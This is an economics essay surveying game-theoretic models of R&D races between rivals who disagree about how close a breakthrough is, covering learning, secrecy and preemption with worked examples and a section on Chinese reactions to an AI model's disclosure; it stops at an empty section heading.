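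This comparison changes both the shape of the cost and the date of payment, but the date is what removes a, since a also cancels if each side pays x²/2 up front. With running costs, a stays in the equation even without discounting, because a side that expects a quick breakthrough expects to pay for fewer years. In that case, two rivals who share a belief each make an effort of 2aV/3, which triples if both come to think the breakthrough is three times nearer.

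Discounting makes the disagreement matter again in the up-front race, but only slightly at ordinary rates. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a gives Vx/(r/a + x + y) − x, so delay has the same effect as a third contestant who always makes an effort of r/a. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that effort is 0.5 by the sceptic's estimate and 0.17 by the believer's. Replacing a sceptical rival with a believer lowers the sceptic's spending only from 2.479 to 2.477. A sceptic would drop out against this believer only if it thought that one unit of effort takes about 178 years, on average, to produce a breakthrough.

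Whether a sceptic speeds up or slows down depends on what the rivals believe and on whether they pay upfront or as the race goes on. Most real projects involve both kinds of cost. A company that has built a data centre can't recover the construction cost when a competitor wins, but it can stop paying for electricity and researchers. Only these running costs give a sceptic the reason to speed up that Reinganum identified, and they may be a small part of the total.

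### When the loser gets something

Escalation also depends on the winner taking most of the prize. Doraszelski analysed the running-cost race with a payoff for the loser, who might be able to copy the invention. Efforts are complements if that payoff is lower than the value of still being in the race, and substitutes if it is higher, because a firm then gains when its rival succeeds.

In Doraszelski's example, two identical firms race for a prize of 0.23, with *a* equal to 1. When the loser gets nothing, each firm makes an effort of 0.167, although 0.085 would be best for the pair. When the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, each makes an effort of 0.073, although 0.129 would be best. The excess effort in the winner-take-all race doesn't depend on a constant hazard rate. Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026) lets identical firms choose any pattern of possible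 breakthrough dates, at a cost, and finds that winner-take-all competition still brings breakthroughs sooner than a planner would choose.

When rivals hold different beliefs, a consolation prize can affect them in opposite ways. A side speeds up in response to its rival's effort if the loser's payoff is below the value it would put on racing alone (efforts are complements), and slows down if the payoff is above that value (efforts are substitutes). At that value, a rival's success leaves the side as well off as having no rival, so it has no reason to react to the rival's effort. With a prize of 10, the threshold is 3.8 for the sceptic and 7.2 for the believer. If the loser gets 5, the believer speeds up when its rival does, but the sceptic slows down, from an effort of 0.58 against another sceptic to 0.56 against a believer.

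Reinganum found that when firms all believe the breakthrough needs less research, the effect on their effort depends on what the loser gets. If the winner takes everything, they work harder at every date. If the loser gets as much as the winner, they work less hard for most of the race. A laboratory that expects to copy the winner within months may therefore do little research even though it thinks the breakthrough is close.

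### An experiment on dynamic races

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested how people behave in a patent race at CIRANO, a research centre in Montreal. They recruited 94 subjects for eight sessions and ran 470 races between randomly matched pairs. In each round, a subject chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. The first to collect 16 points won 20 units of experimental money, and subjects who tied split the prize. If both invested in a round, each received a bonus point, which represented what firms learn from each other. Some pairs started level and others started two or four points apart. Half the races started eight points closer to the finish.

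Unlike in the models above, past effort counted and progress was certain. The theory for this version predicts that tied players will both make the maximum effort. Once a player is at least two points behind, that player should give up, and the leader should make little effort for the rest of the race.

| Average effort | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leading | 1.47 | 1.54 |
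| Following | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Kassab and Xie's subjects worked hardest when they were level and least when they were behind, as the theory predicts. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) had derived a similar pattern in *Dynamic R&D Competition* for a two-stage race with random success, in which the leader works harder than the follower and both speed up if the follower catches up. But the subjects were slow to give up. Those two points behind chose the maximum effort 61 per cent of the time and quit only 21 per cent of the time. Those four points behind chose to do nothing 53 per cent of the time. About 62 per cent of all choices matched the theory, and the match improved with practice.

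Leaders may no longer invest more than followers when luck matters more. Kassab and Xie describe an earlier experiment by Zizzo in which progress was uncertain and leaders invested no more than followers.

None of this tests the effect of disagreement. Kassab and Xie varied the players' positions but not their beliefs, and every subject knew the prize, the costs and the distance to the finish. Followers in their experiment knew they were behind, whereas a sceptic can be level with its rival, or even ahead, and still work less because it thinks the finish is further away.

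## Learning from a rival's successes and failures

The followers in Kassab and Xie's experiment knew how far away the finish was, so they could learn nothing from a rival's progress about how hard the task was. When nobody knows how hard a technology is to build, a rival's progress is evidence of its difficulty. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied firms that are unsure of the hazard rate. If one firm completes an intermediate stage, the other falls behind and is less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it had feared.

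Without this second effect, a small lead can end a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that if two firms would both lose money by racing until a discovery, an arbitrarily small head start for one keeps the other out. In Choi's model, the follower may speed up instead.

### Losing hope as the years pass

A rival's success matters most to a side that was about to give up, and both sides' doubts grow the longer neither succeeds. Suppose each side that works on the prize has a hazard rate of λ if the prize is reachable and no chance of success if it is not. The chance that two sides work for t years without success is then exp(−2λt) if the prize is reachable and 1 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, t years without success therefore multiply the odds that the prize is reachable by exp(−2λt).

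A side that puts the probability at p pays a running cost of c for a year's work and expects to gain about pλV from it, so it quits when p falls to c/(λV). In other settings, a researcher might continue below this point because a success would open up further profitable work. Here the first success ends the race, so it has no such extra value, as Das and Klein (2020) explain in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*.

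Most models of this kind give the rivals a common prior. This example extends them to open disagreement and is not a finding from the literature. Let λ be 0.2 a year, V 100 and c 2, with no discounting, so each side quits when its probability falls to 10 per cent. The believer starts at 90 per cent and the sceptic at 30. Each sees the other's work and results.

The sceptic quits when its odds have fallen from 3/7 to 1/9. While both sides are working, that takes ln(27/7)/0.4, or about 3.4 years. By then the believer's odds have fallen from 9 to 7/3. The believer now works alone, so its odds shrink only half as fast and take another 15.2 years to reach 1/9. It quits after about 18.6 years in total.

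| Years without success | 0 | 3.4 | 10 | 18.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer's probability | 90% | 70% | 38% | 10% |
| Sceptic's probability | 30% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |

After both sides have watched the same failures for 3.4 years, their estimates of the probability that the prize is reachable still differ by 60 percentage points. The believer's odds remain 21 times the sceptic's. If the prize is reachable, there is a 26 per cent chance that the sceptic leaves before anyone succeeds, and a 1 per cent chance that both sides give up.

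The believer also works for longer because the sceptic leaves. It quits once the two sides have put in 22 years of work between them, which would have taken 11 years if both had kept going.

A side may quit early because its running cost is high, even if it was not sceptical. A side that started at 90 per cent would also quit after 3.4 years if its running cost were 14 a year instead of 2, perhaps because its researchers had more valuable work to do elsewhere. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) found a similar pattern in a game of shared experimentation. When simple stopping rules form an equilibrium, the player with the more profitable alternative experiments less. They suggest this is one reason new technologies often come from startups rather than market leaders.

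Firms that can vary their effort reduce it before they quit. In Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, firms that go without success become more pessimistic, cut their investment and may leave. For a similar race, Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, derived that a firm's effort equals the probability it gives to the innovation being feasible, multiplied by the effort it would make if it were sure the innovation was feasible.

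More competitors therefore raise effort early in Hussain's race and lower it later. Adding a third firm to a two-firm race raises each firm's initial effort by 20 per cent, but three firms that fail together lose hope faster than two. In the long run each firm's effort settles at r/(nλ), where r is the discount rate and n the number of firms, so adding the third firm lowers it by a third. Hussain's firms never stop altogether, partly because they pay no fixed running cost. The steady level also depends on Hussain discounting the costs of research but not the prize, which makes later research cheaper relative to the prize; if r is zero, effort falls towards zero.

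### When a rival's success is good news

Suppose the believer demonstrates a partial success that neither side had planned for, just before the sceptic quits. The demonstration proves that the prize is reachable and leaves one final step, which the believer completes at a hazard rate of 0.2. The sceptic must repeat the demonstration, also at a rate of 0.2, before it can attempt the final step.

The sceptic's probability that the prize is reachable jumps from 10 per cent to 100, but its chance of winning is only one in four, because it has an even chance of catching up before the believer finishes and then an even chance of winning once level. The race lasts another 3.75 years on average, so the sceptic expects to win 25 and spend 7.5. It stays because it now expects a net gain of 17.5, whereas a moment earlier it expected to gain nothing. If it had left, the believer would have taken another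 five years on average to finish.

A follower that knows the prize is reachable stays in this race if V is above 3c/λ, which is 30 here. If the prize were worth 25, a follower would leave on hearing the news, even though the news had removed its doubts. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, derived the corresponding condition for a race in separate periods. If a firm pays c for a chance q of success in each period, the follower stays when the prize is above

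2c/(q(2 − q)) + 2c/(q(1 − q))

The first term is the smallest prize that makes a level race over the last stage worth running, and the second is the additional prize needed to make catching up worthwhile. If c = 1 and q = 0.1, the follower needs a prize of at least 32.7.

This condition does not depend on the follower's earlier belief, but that belief determines whether the rival's success was welcome. The table applies to a side in the example whose rival would not have quit first.

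| Probability before the demonstration | 10% | 30% | 56% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff before | 0 | 5.3 | 17.5 | 37.8 | 45 |
| Expected payoff after | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

A side that was less than about 56 per cent sure gains more from what it learns than it loses by falling behind. Above that level, the loss is larger. A side that was 90 per cent sure loses over half its expected payoff, but it carries on because the remaining 17.5 is still better than the zero it would get by quitting.

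The believer would prefer that the sceptic had not seen the demonstration, because it expects to keep 90 with the sceptic gone but only 67.5 with the sceptic back in the race. If the believer had hidden the demonstration, the sceptic would not have guessed it from the believer's persistence, because the sceptic expected a believer to continue for many years anyway. Dosis and Muthoo note that a leader should announce an early success at once if the prize is small enough for the news to drive the follower out, and hide it if the prize is large enough for the follower to stay. Choi suggests that this kind of learning may help explain why firms sometimes shelve their innovations.

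Physics offers an example of a success that drew competitors in. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller announced superconductivity in ceramics at about 35 kelvin, a temperature at which it had seemed impossible. According to an account that Dosis and Muthoo quote, hundreds of scientists rushed into the field after a New York conference where another team presented materials that superconducted at around 90 kelvin.

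A false announcement can have the same effect. Hussain recounts how Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced cold fusion in 1989 based on a single experiment, partly because they feared that an Italian team would announce first. Laboratories rushed to repeat the result, most of them failed, and research tapered off. A sceptic can reasonably join such a rush. In the example, repeating the demonstration would put the sceptic in a level race worth 45, so it is worth trying if the sceptic thinks the announcement has more than a 22 per cent chance of being true. A sceptic who starts at 10 per cent would reach 22 per cent if the announcement were only about 2.6 times as likely when the prize is reachable as when it is not.

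### Letting the rival do the experiments

If each side can learn from the other's results, each may prefer to wait while the other experiments. Economists study this with a two-armed bandit, a choice between a safe slot machine with a known payout and a risky one whose quality nobody knows. In Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, a good risky machine pays out at random times with a constant hazard rate, and a bad one never pays. Each player has its own copy of the same two machines and sees the others' choices and results. One payout from a risky machine proves that all the risky machines are good, and all the players can then profit from them.

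Suppose the safe machine pays 2 a year, a good risky machine pays 100 every five years on average, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. A player who cared only about immediate income would abandon the risky machine once the probability that it is good fell to 10 per cent. A lone player who looks ahead continues until the probability falls to 2.2 per cent, because a success would bring in money for years. Two players who cooperate continue until it falls to 1.2 per cent, because a success would help them both.

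Keller and colleagues found that if the players do not cooperate, in the symmetric equilibrium they stop at 2.2 per cent, as each would alone. They also cut back before that point, since each would like the other to bear the cost of the trials. Because of this free-riding, they learn less than they would as a team.

A winner-take-all prize removes much of the reason to free-ride, because a rival's final success is worth nothing to the loser. In Das and Klein's model, two firms can seek a breakthrough by an established method or by an innovative one that may not work. If the firms are equally able, each drops the innovative method exactly when a cartel would. If one firm is less able, it persists with the innovative method for too long when the winner takes everything.

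For example, suppose the established method has a hazard rate of 0.1. If the innovative method works, its rate is 0.2 for the stronger firm and 0.15 for the weaker one. If each firm considered only its own chance of an immediate breakthrough, the weaker firm should return to the established method when the probability that the innovative method works falls to 67 per cent, and the stronger firm should do so at 50 per cent. But every failure by the weaker firm also lowers the stronger firm's confidence in the innovative method and leads it to abandon that method sooner. The weaker firm therefore continues below 67 per cent to discourage its rival.

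A sceptic could discourage a believer in this way too, because a public failure lowers both sides' odds by the same factor whatever their priors. The sceptic in the earlier example has no reason to, since it has no second method and gains nothing from discouraging the believer once it has left the race.

Das and Klein also describe a 2018 model by Wong in which the firms do have different priors, but one firm's technology may work when the other's does not, so neither learns from the other's failures. If the winner takes everything, the firms together do more research than would maximize their joint payoff. Changing patent strength cannot fully correct this, because either the pessimistic firm quits too late or the optimistic one quits too soon.

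Firms free-ride again when the race has an intermediate stage and the prize is large, because a firm can let its rival prove that the project is feasible and still have a chance of winning. A larger prize can therefore lead both firms to give up sooner. In Dosis and Muthoo's race, with c = 1 and q = 0.1, firms racing for a prize slightly below 32.7 keep looking for the first success until the probability they assign to the project being feasible falls to 44 per cent. If the prize is slightly above 32.7, they stop at 58 per cent, because the follower will stay in the race and being the leader is worth less.

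The sceptic in the example loses nothing by leaving after 3.4 years if it can return when the believer demonstrates a partial success. A sceptic that expected the first success to be only partial would leave even earlier. In a passage that Dosis and Muthoo quote, Choi also noted that every firm might prefer the others to enter first, and that a firm that has dropped out could return after the remaining firm succeeds.

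Rivals may also be unable to see each other's experiments. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies players who watch for a public breakdown, a piece of bad news that settles the question. When the players' actions are hidden, they choose at random when to stop, and their beliefs diverge even though they started with the same priors. A laboratory that has secretly failed for three years should be more pessimistic than a competitor that doesn't know about those failures.

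### Persuading a colleague and persuading a rival

A player that gains from others' discoveries may want to encourage their efforts. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016) adds private information to the two-player bandit. Only one player receives an early hint about the quality of the risky project. If that player keeps working hard through a run of failures, the uninformed player takes this as a sign that the hint was good and increases its own effort. The informed player benefits from this extra effort, so it may work hard for a while even if the hint was bad. Total effort can therefore rise even as the public results get worse.

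A rival's high effort can still reveal good news, and its decision to quit can reveal bad news. But the informed rival no longer wants to share its optimism and would rather look discouraged, because a more confident opponent works harder against it. When rivals openly disagree, their effort reveals nothing about the technology.

*Fighting for Lemons* describes how private information can encourage the loser of an early stage. The rivals compete in several stages for a prize that is worth the same to both, and each has its own estimate of that value. Losing a stage suggests that the rival's estimate is high, and so that the prize is worth more than the loser thought, which can offset the discouragement of falling behind. A sceptic that thinks its rival is deluded would not raise its own estimate, so losing would only discourage it.

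Persuasion works differently in Bonomi's teams, where colleagues disagree openly. The optimist works harder to win over the others, while the pessimists work less because they expect an early result to disappoint their colleagues and reduce later effort. The optimist adds more effort than the pessimists withdraw, because the optimist expects more from any work that a success would inspire. A more divided team therefore produces more than a less divided one with the same average optimism.

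These incentives should reverse between rivals, although this is a deduction from Bonomi's model, not one of his results. In the lottery contest with values of 100 and 20, the believer's expected payoff is 69.4. If a visible success made the sceptic value the prize at 100 too, that payoff would fall to 25. The believer therefore has reason to delay or conceal early results, unless they would drive the sceptic out. The sceptic's expected payoff would rise from 0.56 to 5 if the believer also valued the prize at 20, so the sceptic should be keener to produce early results that it expects to disappoint the believer.

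Bonomi cites the space race as a case in which conflicting beliefs drove innovation. But in that race the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to impress newly independent countries that had to choose between their systems. If a believer gains enough from persuading onlookers, it may want to display a success even when doing so strengthens its rival.

### Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos

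In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a language model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic showed what the model could do but restricted access to it. Chinese laboratories learned that such a model was possible but could not use it, much like the sceptic who sees a demonstration and still has to reproduce it.

Chinese reactions to Mythos show both of Choi's effects. In June, Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, said China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year, as the newsletter ChinaTalk reported in *China's Mythos Moment*. An earlier issue, *Claude Mythos*, reported that Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, was pessimistic about the prospects of open laboratories with less capable models.

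Chinese officials had another reason to react because they privately feared that Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026). Writing from a Chinese think tank, Li called the model's arrival a "startling breakthrough moment" and warned that it might intensify geopolitical competition (*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, 2026).

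Fear of this kind can keep a side in the race without changing its estimate of what is feasible. Suppose the sceptic in the earlier example would lose 100 if the believer won, and expects the believer never to quit. Winning would then bring the sceptic 100 and spare it a loss of 100, so it quits when its estimate falls to c/(λ × 200), or 5 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. It therefore stays for 5.2 years instead of 3.4.

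The evidence that Mythos taught Chinese developers what was feasible is weaker than the evidence of fear. Tang's forecast does not show what Tang believed before April, and Tang, as the cofounder of a laboratory, has good reason to sound confident. Some developers were already convinced that AI could soon help improve itself. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, said in March that there was an "implementable and actionable path" to models that evolve by themselves. Anthropic had not yet disclosed Mythos, so it cannot have caused that belief.

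A model's skill at hacking is also better evidence about hacking than about AGI. Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), and a sceptic could accept everything Anthropic showed and still think AGI is distant. In September, five months after the disclosure, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) reported that Chinese officials were still focused on spreading AI through the economy and keeping it under state control. If Chinese investment rose after April, the total would not show whether the cause was fear or new confidence. Spending on cyber defence would point to fear, but a laboratory that moved its own computing power into building a similar model might be acting on either.

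## An R&D race in which one side knows more about whether the prize exists

A rival with private evidence about a technology reveals some of it by staying in the race or leaving. In *Startups and Upstarts*, Awaya and Krishna (2021) studied a race in which both sides have such evidence but one side's is more reliable. They found that the side with the less reliable evidence can win more often and earn more.

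Two firms, an incumbent and a startup, compete for an innovation that may be infeasible. Before the race, each receives a private signal, good or bad, about whether the innovation is feasible, and the incumbent's signal is more often right. The firms are otherwise identical, with the same running cost, the same prize and the same hazard rate if the innovation is feasible. Each firm decides only when to quit. Its rival sees the exit immediately, and a firm that quits cannot return.

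The example below uses Awaya and Krishna's formulas with the numbers from the earlier race between a believer and a sceptic: a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, a prize of 100, a running cost of 2 a year and no discounting. As before, a firm with nothing more to learn about its rival's signal quits when its estimate of the probability that the prize exists falls to 10 per cent. Both firms start from a prior of 50 per cent. The incumbent's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the startup's 70 per cent.

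### Who quits when

| Incumbent's signal | Startup's signal | Probability given both signals | Incumbent quits after | Startup quits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 90% | 11.1 years | 11.1 years |
| Good | Bad | 63% | 6.8 years | 6.8 years |
| Bad | Good | 37% | 2.0 years | 6.3 years |
| Bad | Bad | 9.7% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

An incumbent with a bad signal initially puts the chance that the prize exists at 20 per cent. After both firms have failed for two years, its estimate is down to 10 per cent, so it quits. An incumbent with a good signal starts at 80 per cent and stays. The startup therefore learns the incumbent's signal at the two-year mark. If the startup's own signal was good, its estimate rises from 51 per cent to 81 if the incumbent stays and falls to 21 if it leaves. If its own signal was bad, its estimate rises from 16 per cent to 43 if the incumbent stays and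 falls to 4.5 if it leaves, in which case the startup leaves too.

A startup with a bad signal gives up after 6.8 years, so the incumbent learns the startup's signal only if the incumbent is still racing then. At that point, before seeing what the startup does, the incumbent puts the chance that the prize exists at 21 per cent. If the startup quits, that estimate falls to 10 per cent and the incumbent quits immediately too. If the startup stays, the estimate rises to 38 per cent and both continue until 11.1 years.

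In three of the four cases, the firms leave together and have equal chances of winning. When the incumbent's signal is bad and the startup's is good, the startup works alone for 4.2 years after the incumbent leaves. The startup's whole advantage comes from this case. If the innovation is feasible, the startup wins 48.0 per cent of the time and the incumbent 44.4 per cent. The startup's expected payoff is 17.3 and the incumbent's is 16.8. The advantage disappears if the incumbent's signal is perfect or the startup's is worthless, because the startup then has no reason to continue once the incumbent leaves.

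Awaya and Krishna point out that when a startup carries on after an experienced incumbent has given up, it may be acting on its own good signal, having already allowed for the incumbent's bad one. It may still look overconfident to an observer.

### Why the incumbent does not wait to learn

A pessimistic incumbent would have to stay in the race for 6.8 years to find out what the startup knows. But it would want to stop after 4.1 years even if it were certain that the startup's signal was good, so the information would come too late. The startup can learn the incumbent's more reliable signal after only two years. Awaya and Krishna conclude that better information puts the incumbent at a disadvantage because it weakens the incumbent's incentive to learn from its rival.

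They checked this explanation by assuming that neither firm can see the other quit. The better-informed firm, the incumbent, then earns more. In the example, it earns 17.3 and the startup earns 16.1. Each firm wins 47.1 per cent of the time if the innovation is feasible, but the incumbent wastes less money if it is infeasible.

The incumbent would still not gain by knowing less. It would earn 15.4 instead of 16.8 if it replaced its experienced researchers with newcomers who had no idea whether the innovation was feasible. It could learn from the startup, but it would lose more information than it gained. The uninformed side also won more often in Wärneryd's contest over a prize of uncertain size, but there it earned less than its rival.

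If the two signals are almost equally reliable, there is also an equilibrium with the roles reversed, in which a pessimistic startup leaves early and the incumbent learns from it. Awaya and Krishna prove that the outcome in the table is the only one possible when the incumbent's signal is much better than the startup's. The gap in the example is large enough, for the following reasons:

- An optimistic incumbent will not quit before 6.8 years, because it would want to stay that long even if it knew that the startup's signal was bad.
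- A pessimistic incumbent will not stay beyond 4.1 years, so by then the startup will know which kind of incumbent it faces.
- On its own signal alone, a pessimistic startup would quit after 3.4 years. Waiting until 4.1 costs it about 0.2 on average, and the chance to continue against an optimistic incumbent is worth about 0.8, so it waits.
- A pessimistic incumbent therefore can't learn anything from the startup in the first 4.1 years, and it leaves after two.

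### Why the last firm regrets staying

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies a similar race in which signals can take any value in a range and costs and prizes may differ between firms. A firm with a better signal stays longer, so a firm that is still racing must have had a signal above a certain level. Its rival doesn't know how far above, so it averages over the possibilities. When the firm quits, the rival learns that the signal was the lowest of those possibilities. The rival then becomes more pessimistic about the project and may quit immediately, wishing it had done so earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

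To illustrate the model, suppose each firm has privately run a pilot that succeeds at the same unknown hazard rate as the innovation itself, so a quick pilot suggests a higher rate. If both pilot times were public, the expected hazard rate would be 3/(2 + M) a month, where M is the total number of months the two firms have spent on pilots and on the race. With a prize of 100 and a running cost of 10 a month, a firm should quit when this rate falls to 0.1, which happens when M reaches 28.

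If the pilots took six and seven months, firms that shared their results would both stop after racing for 7.5 months. When the results are secret, the firm with the seven-month pilot quits after 9.0 months. The firm with the six-month pilot had planned to stay until 9.7 months. Just before its rival quits, it knows only that the rival's pilot took seven months or less, and it estimates the hazard rate at 0.104. When the rival quits, it learns that the pilot took the full seven months, lowers its estimate to 0.091, and quits as well, so both firms have stayed 1.5 months too long.

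The firm that leaves first can also have reason to think it quit too soon, as when the other firm's pilot took only one month and that firm carries on alone. In Awaya and Krishna's race, a pessimistic incumbent quits too soon when the startup's signal is good, and both firms stay too long when both signals are bad.

Moscarini and Squintani suggest using simultaneous exits to detect private information. If the signals were public, firms with different costs would almost always quit at different times. Their example is "fifth-generation" computers, which were meant to use massive parallelism. Programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe pursued them in the 1980s and abandoned them in the early 1990s. The example is weak evidence because the few machines that reached the market had failed commercially. This failure was public and could have persuaded all four programmes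 to stop even if none had learned anything from another's decision.

### Why secrecy can make research too slow

If the pilots took one month and seven months, firms that shared their results would both race for 10.0 months. If they kept the results secret, the pessimistic firm would leave after 9.0 months and the optimistic one after 11.0. The total is 20 months of work either way, but secrecy delays some of it, which is a loss for anyone who discounts the future.

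*Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani 2007), an earlier version of the paper, compares the secretive race with a team that pools its signals and maximizes joint profit. Secrecy leads to too little research when the signals are far apart, because the pessimist leaves early, and too much when they are close, because both firms suffer the survivor's curse. On average, discounted research spending is too low if the project is promising enough and the team is impatient enough, and too high if the project is unpromising or the team is very patient. Firms won't correct this by sharing good news, because doing so would attract competitors.

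Awaya and Krishna conclude that competition produces too much research, which appears to be the opposite result. They measure the amount of research by the chance that anyone ever succeeds. If the innovation in the example is feasible, that chance is 92 per cent with secret signals and 89 per cent with pooled ones. The difference comes from the case in which both signals are bad. Pooling would keep both firms out, but with secret signals they work for two years before giving up. When only the startup's signal is good, the firms do 8.3 years of work in total with or without pooling, but secrecy spreads it over a longer period. So secrecy can make eventual success more likely but delay it. Both comparisons count only the firms' profits, not any harm the innovation might do to others.

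### When each side thinks the other is mistaken

All of these inferences require a firm to believe that its rival knows something. Suppose instead that the firms disagree openly, each trusting its own signal and considering the other's worthless. Neither paper covers this case, so the results below extend Awaya and Krishna's model.

A pessimistic incumbent still leaves after two years. After it leaves, an optimistic startup still puts the probability that the prize exists at 51 per cent, instead of cutting it to 21, and works alone until 13.2 years have passed, more than twice as long as before. A pessimistic startup stays for 4.7 years instead of following the incumbent out after two. Two optimists leave earlier than before, because neither takes the other's persistence as good news. The startup leaves after 7.6 years and the incumbent after 10.3, whereas both would otherwise have stayed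 for 11.1.

| | Each learns from the other | Each dismisses the other |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wins, if feasible | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Startup wins, if feasible | 48.0% | 47.8% |
| Incumbent's expected payoff | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Startup's expected payoff | 17.3 | 14.8 |

The payoffs in the last column are averages over the true odds, not what each firm expects. The startup loses its advantage, which came from learning the incumbent's signal cheaply. The incumbent's more reliable signal gives it stronger opinions, so it quits sooner when pessimistic and stays longer when optimistic. As long as even a pessimistic firm initially puts the chance that the project is feasible above 10 per cent, these two effects cancel and the firms win equally often. The startup still earns less because it spends more on infeasible projects.

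The survivor's curse also disappears, because a believer that watches a sceptic leave thinks the sceptic has made an error and so has no reason to regret its own decision. Firms therefore don't leave together unless their opinions and costs happen to match or public news convinces them both. If one firm closes its programme and its rival immediately does the same, with no public news to explain it, the rival probably took the first firm's judgement seriously.

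Both papers find that the pessimist leaves first and that the optimist is then more likely to win, and open disagreement strengthens this result. Research still slows down when the pessimist leaves, but secrecy is no longer the cause. Publishing the signals would not bring back a pessimist that thinks the optimist's signal is worthless.

Real rivals probably fall between these cases and give each other's judgement some weight. When the incumbent in the example leaves after two years, a pessimistic startup follows immediately only if it thinks the incumbent's signal is right at least 63 per cent of the time. A government that thinks its rival's experts are right only slightly more than half the time would carry on.

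### Why the models fit states badly

To defend the assumption that quitting is visible, Awaya and Krishna note that American drug companies must register their trials and report progress, and that firms in other industries must tell investors about their research. But a state can run and close a programme in secret, and it may want its rival to keep wasting money. Akcigit and Liu argue in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (2011) that firms hide their dead ends because they benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction. If states do the same, the version of the model with hidden exits fits them better, and in that version the better-informed side earns more.

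Even a public closure may be hard to interpret, because a country may have dozens of laboratories and one closing doesn't mean that the country has left the race.

The assumption that quitting is final is even harder to apply to states. Moscarini and Squintani justify it by saying that quitting means dismissing a research team and losing its special facilities, which would be expensive to rebuild. A state that stops a programme may keep its researchers and computers working on related projects, and a later government can restart it.

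Cheap re-entry would undo the startup's advantage in the example. When a pessimistic incumbent quits after two years and sees the startup stay, it learns that the startup's signal was good, and its estimate rises from 10 to 21 per cent. Returning is then worth about 1.9 to it if the startup keeps racing, so it would return even if restarting cost almost as much as one year's running cost. But if firms could return this easily, quitting would reveal less, because an optimistic startup might pause to look pessimistic, hoping that the incumbent would stay away.

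Both models also assume that a firm must either race at full effort or quit. A state can instead cut a programme's budget by 90% and keep a small team in case the technology starts to work, and its rival may not be able to tell the reduced programme from a full one or a closed one. Moscarini and Squintani expected the survivor's curse to persist if firms could vary their effort, but they did not prove it.

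## A race to deploy first under a shared risk of catastrophe

The firms in Awaya and Krishna's race choose only when to give up, whereas rivals that already have a working technology must choose when to release it. Each would gain by waiting, because the market is growing or the technology is still unreliable, but the other may release first and take the prize. Game theorists call this a preemption game.

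Suppose that deploying a technology costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and that the value of a success grows by 5 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a side with no rival does best to wait until that value reaches 4, when it expects a profit of 1. If it has an identical rival and the second to deploy gets nothing, it can't wait that long. Each side would rather deploy at 3.9 than come second at 4, rather deploy at 3.8 than come second at 3.9, and so on down to 2, where the expected profit is zero and deploying first is no better than coming second. The fear of coming second therefore brings deployment forward by 14 years, the time the value takes to grow from 2 to 4.

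Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes leading and following equally profitable, though this does not hold in general with more firms. They also found that if a firm gains little enough by moving first, both firms can adopt the technology late.

Rivals may also hold off when moving first doesn't guarantee a win. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied firms that choose when to start their research, and luck then decides who finishes first. A firm that starts early may only provoke its rival into starting too, so both may wait longer than a firm with no rival would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

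### When progress is hidden

In these models each side knows how well placed the other is. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) instead studies rivals who improve an innovation in secret and choose when to patent it. Improvements arrive at random, and each side sees only its own improvements and whether the other has patented yet. In the paper's equilibrium, a side patents once its innovation is worth more than a threshold, which falls over time.

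For example, suppose each side makes one improvement a year on average, worth 10 on average, and pays 6 a year to keep working. The discount rate is 10 per cent and the loser gets nothing. A side with no rival would keep improving its innovation until it was worth 40. With a rival, Hopenhayn and Squintani's formulas give a patenting threshold that starts at 6.4 and falls towards 3.6. At the start, the rival has nothing and would need a large improvement to reach the threshold. Later, a rival that still hasn't patented is probably just below the threshold, so its next improvement, however small, is likely to end the race.

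If both sides could see each other's progress, they would stop by the time their innovations were worth a combined 7.3. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that secrecy makes these races last longer, because a side that can't tell how close its rival is has less reason to stop early out of fear. But if neither side's innovation affects what the other would earn from coming second, they still stop sooner than a team that shared its information and profits.

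A larger prize can also make them wait. In the example, doubling what every innovation earns raises the eventual threshold from 3.6 to 6.4 in the original units, because the yearly cost of 6 is now smaller relative to what another improvement would bring. The opposite can happen when research is cheap and turning an innovation into a product is expensive.

Secrecy has a different effect when it hides the final move as well as the progress towards it. In Bai (2022), *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, players test a risky project without seeing the rival's results or whether the rival has already acted. Bai argues that this strengthens the urge to act first, so the players tend to do less testing.

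### Why the cost of catastrophe drops out

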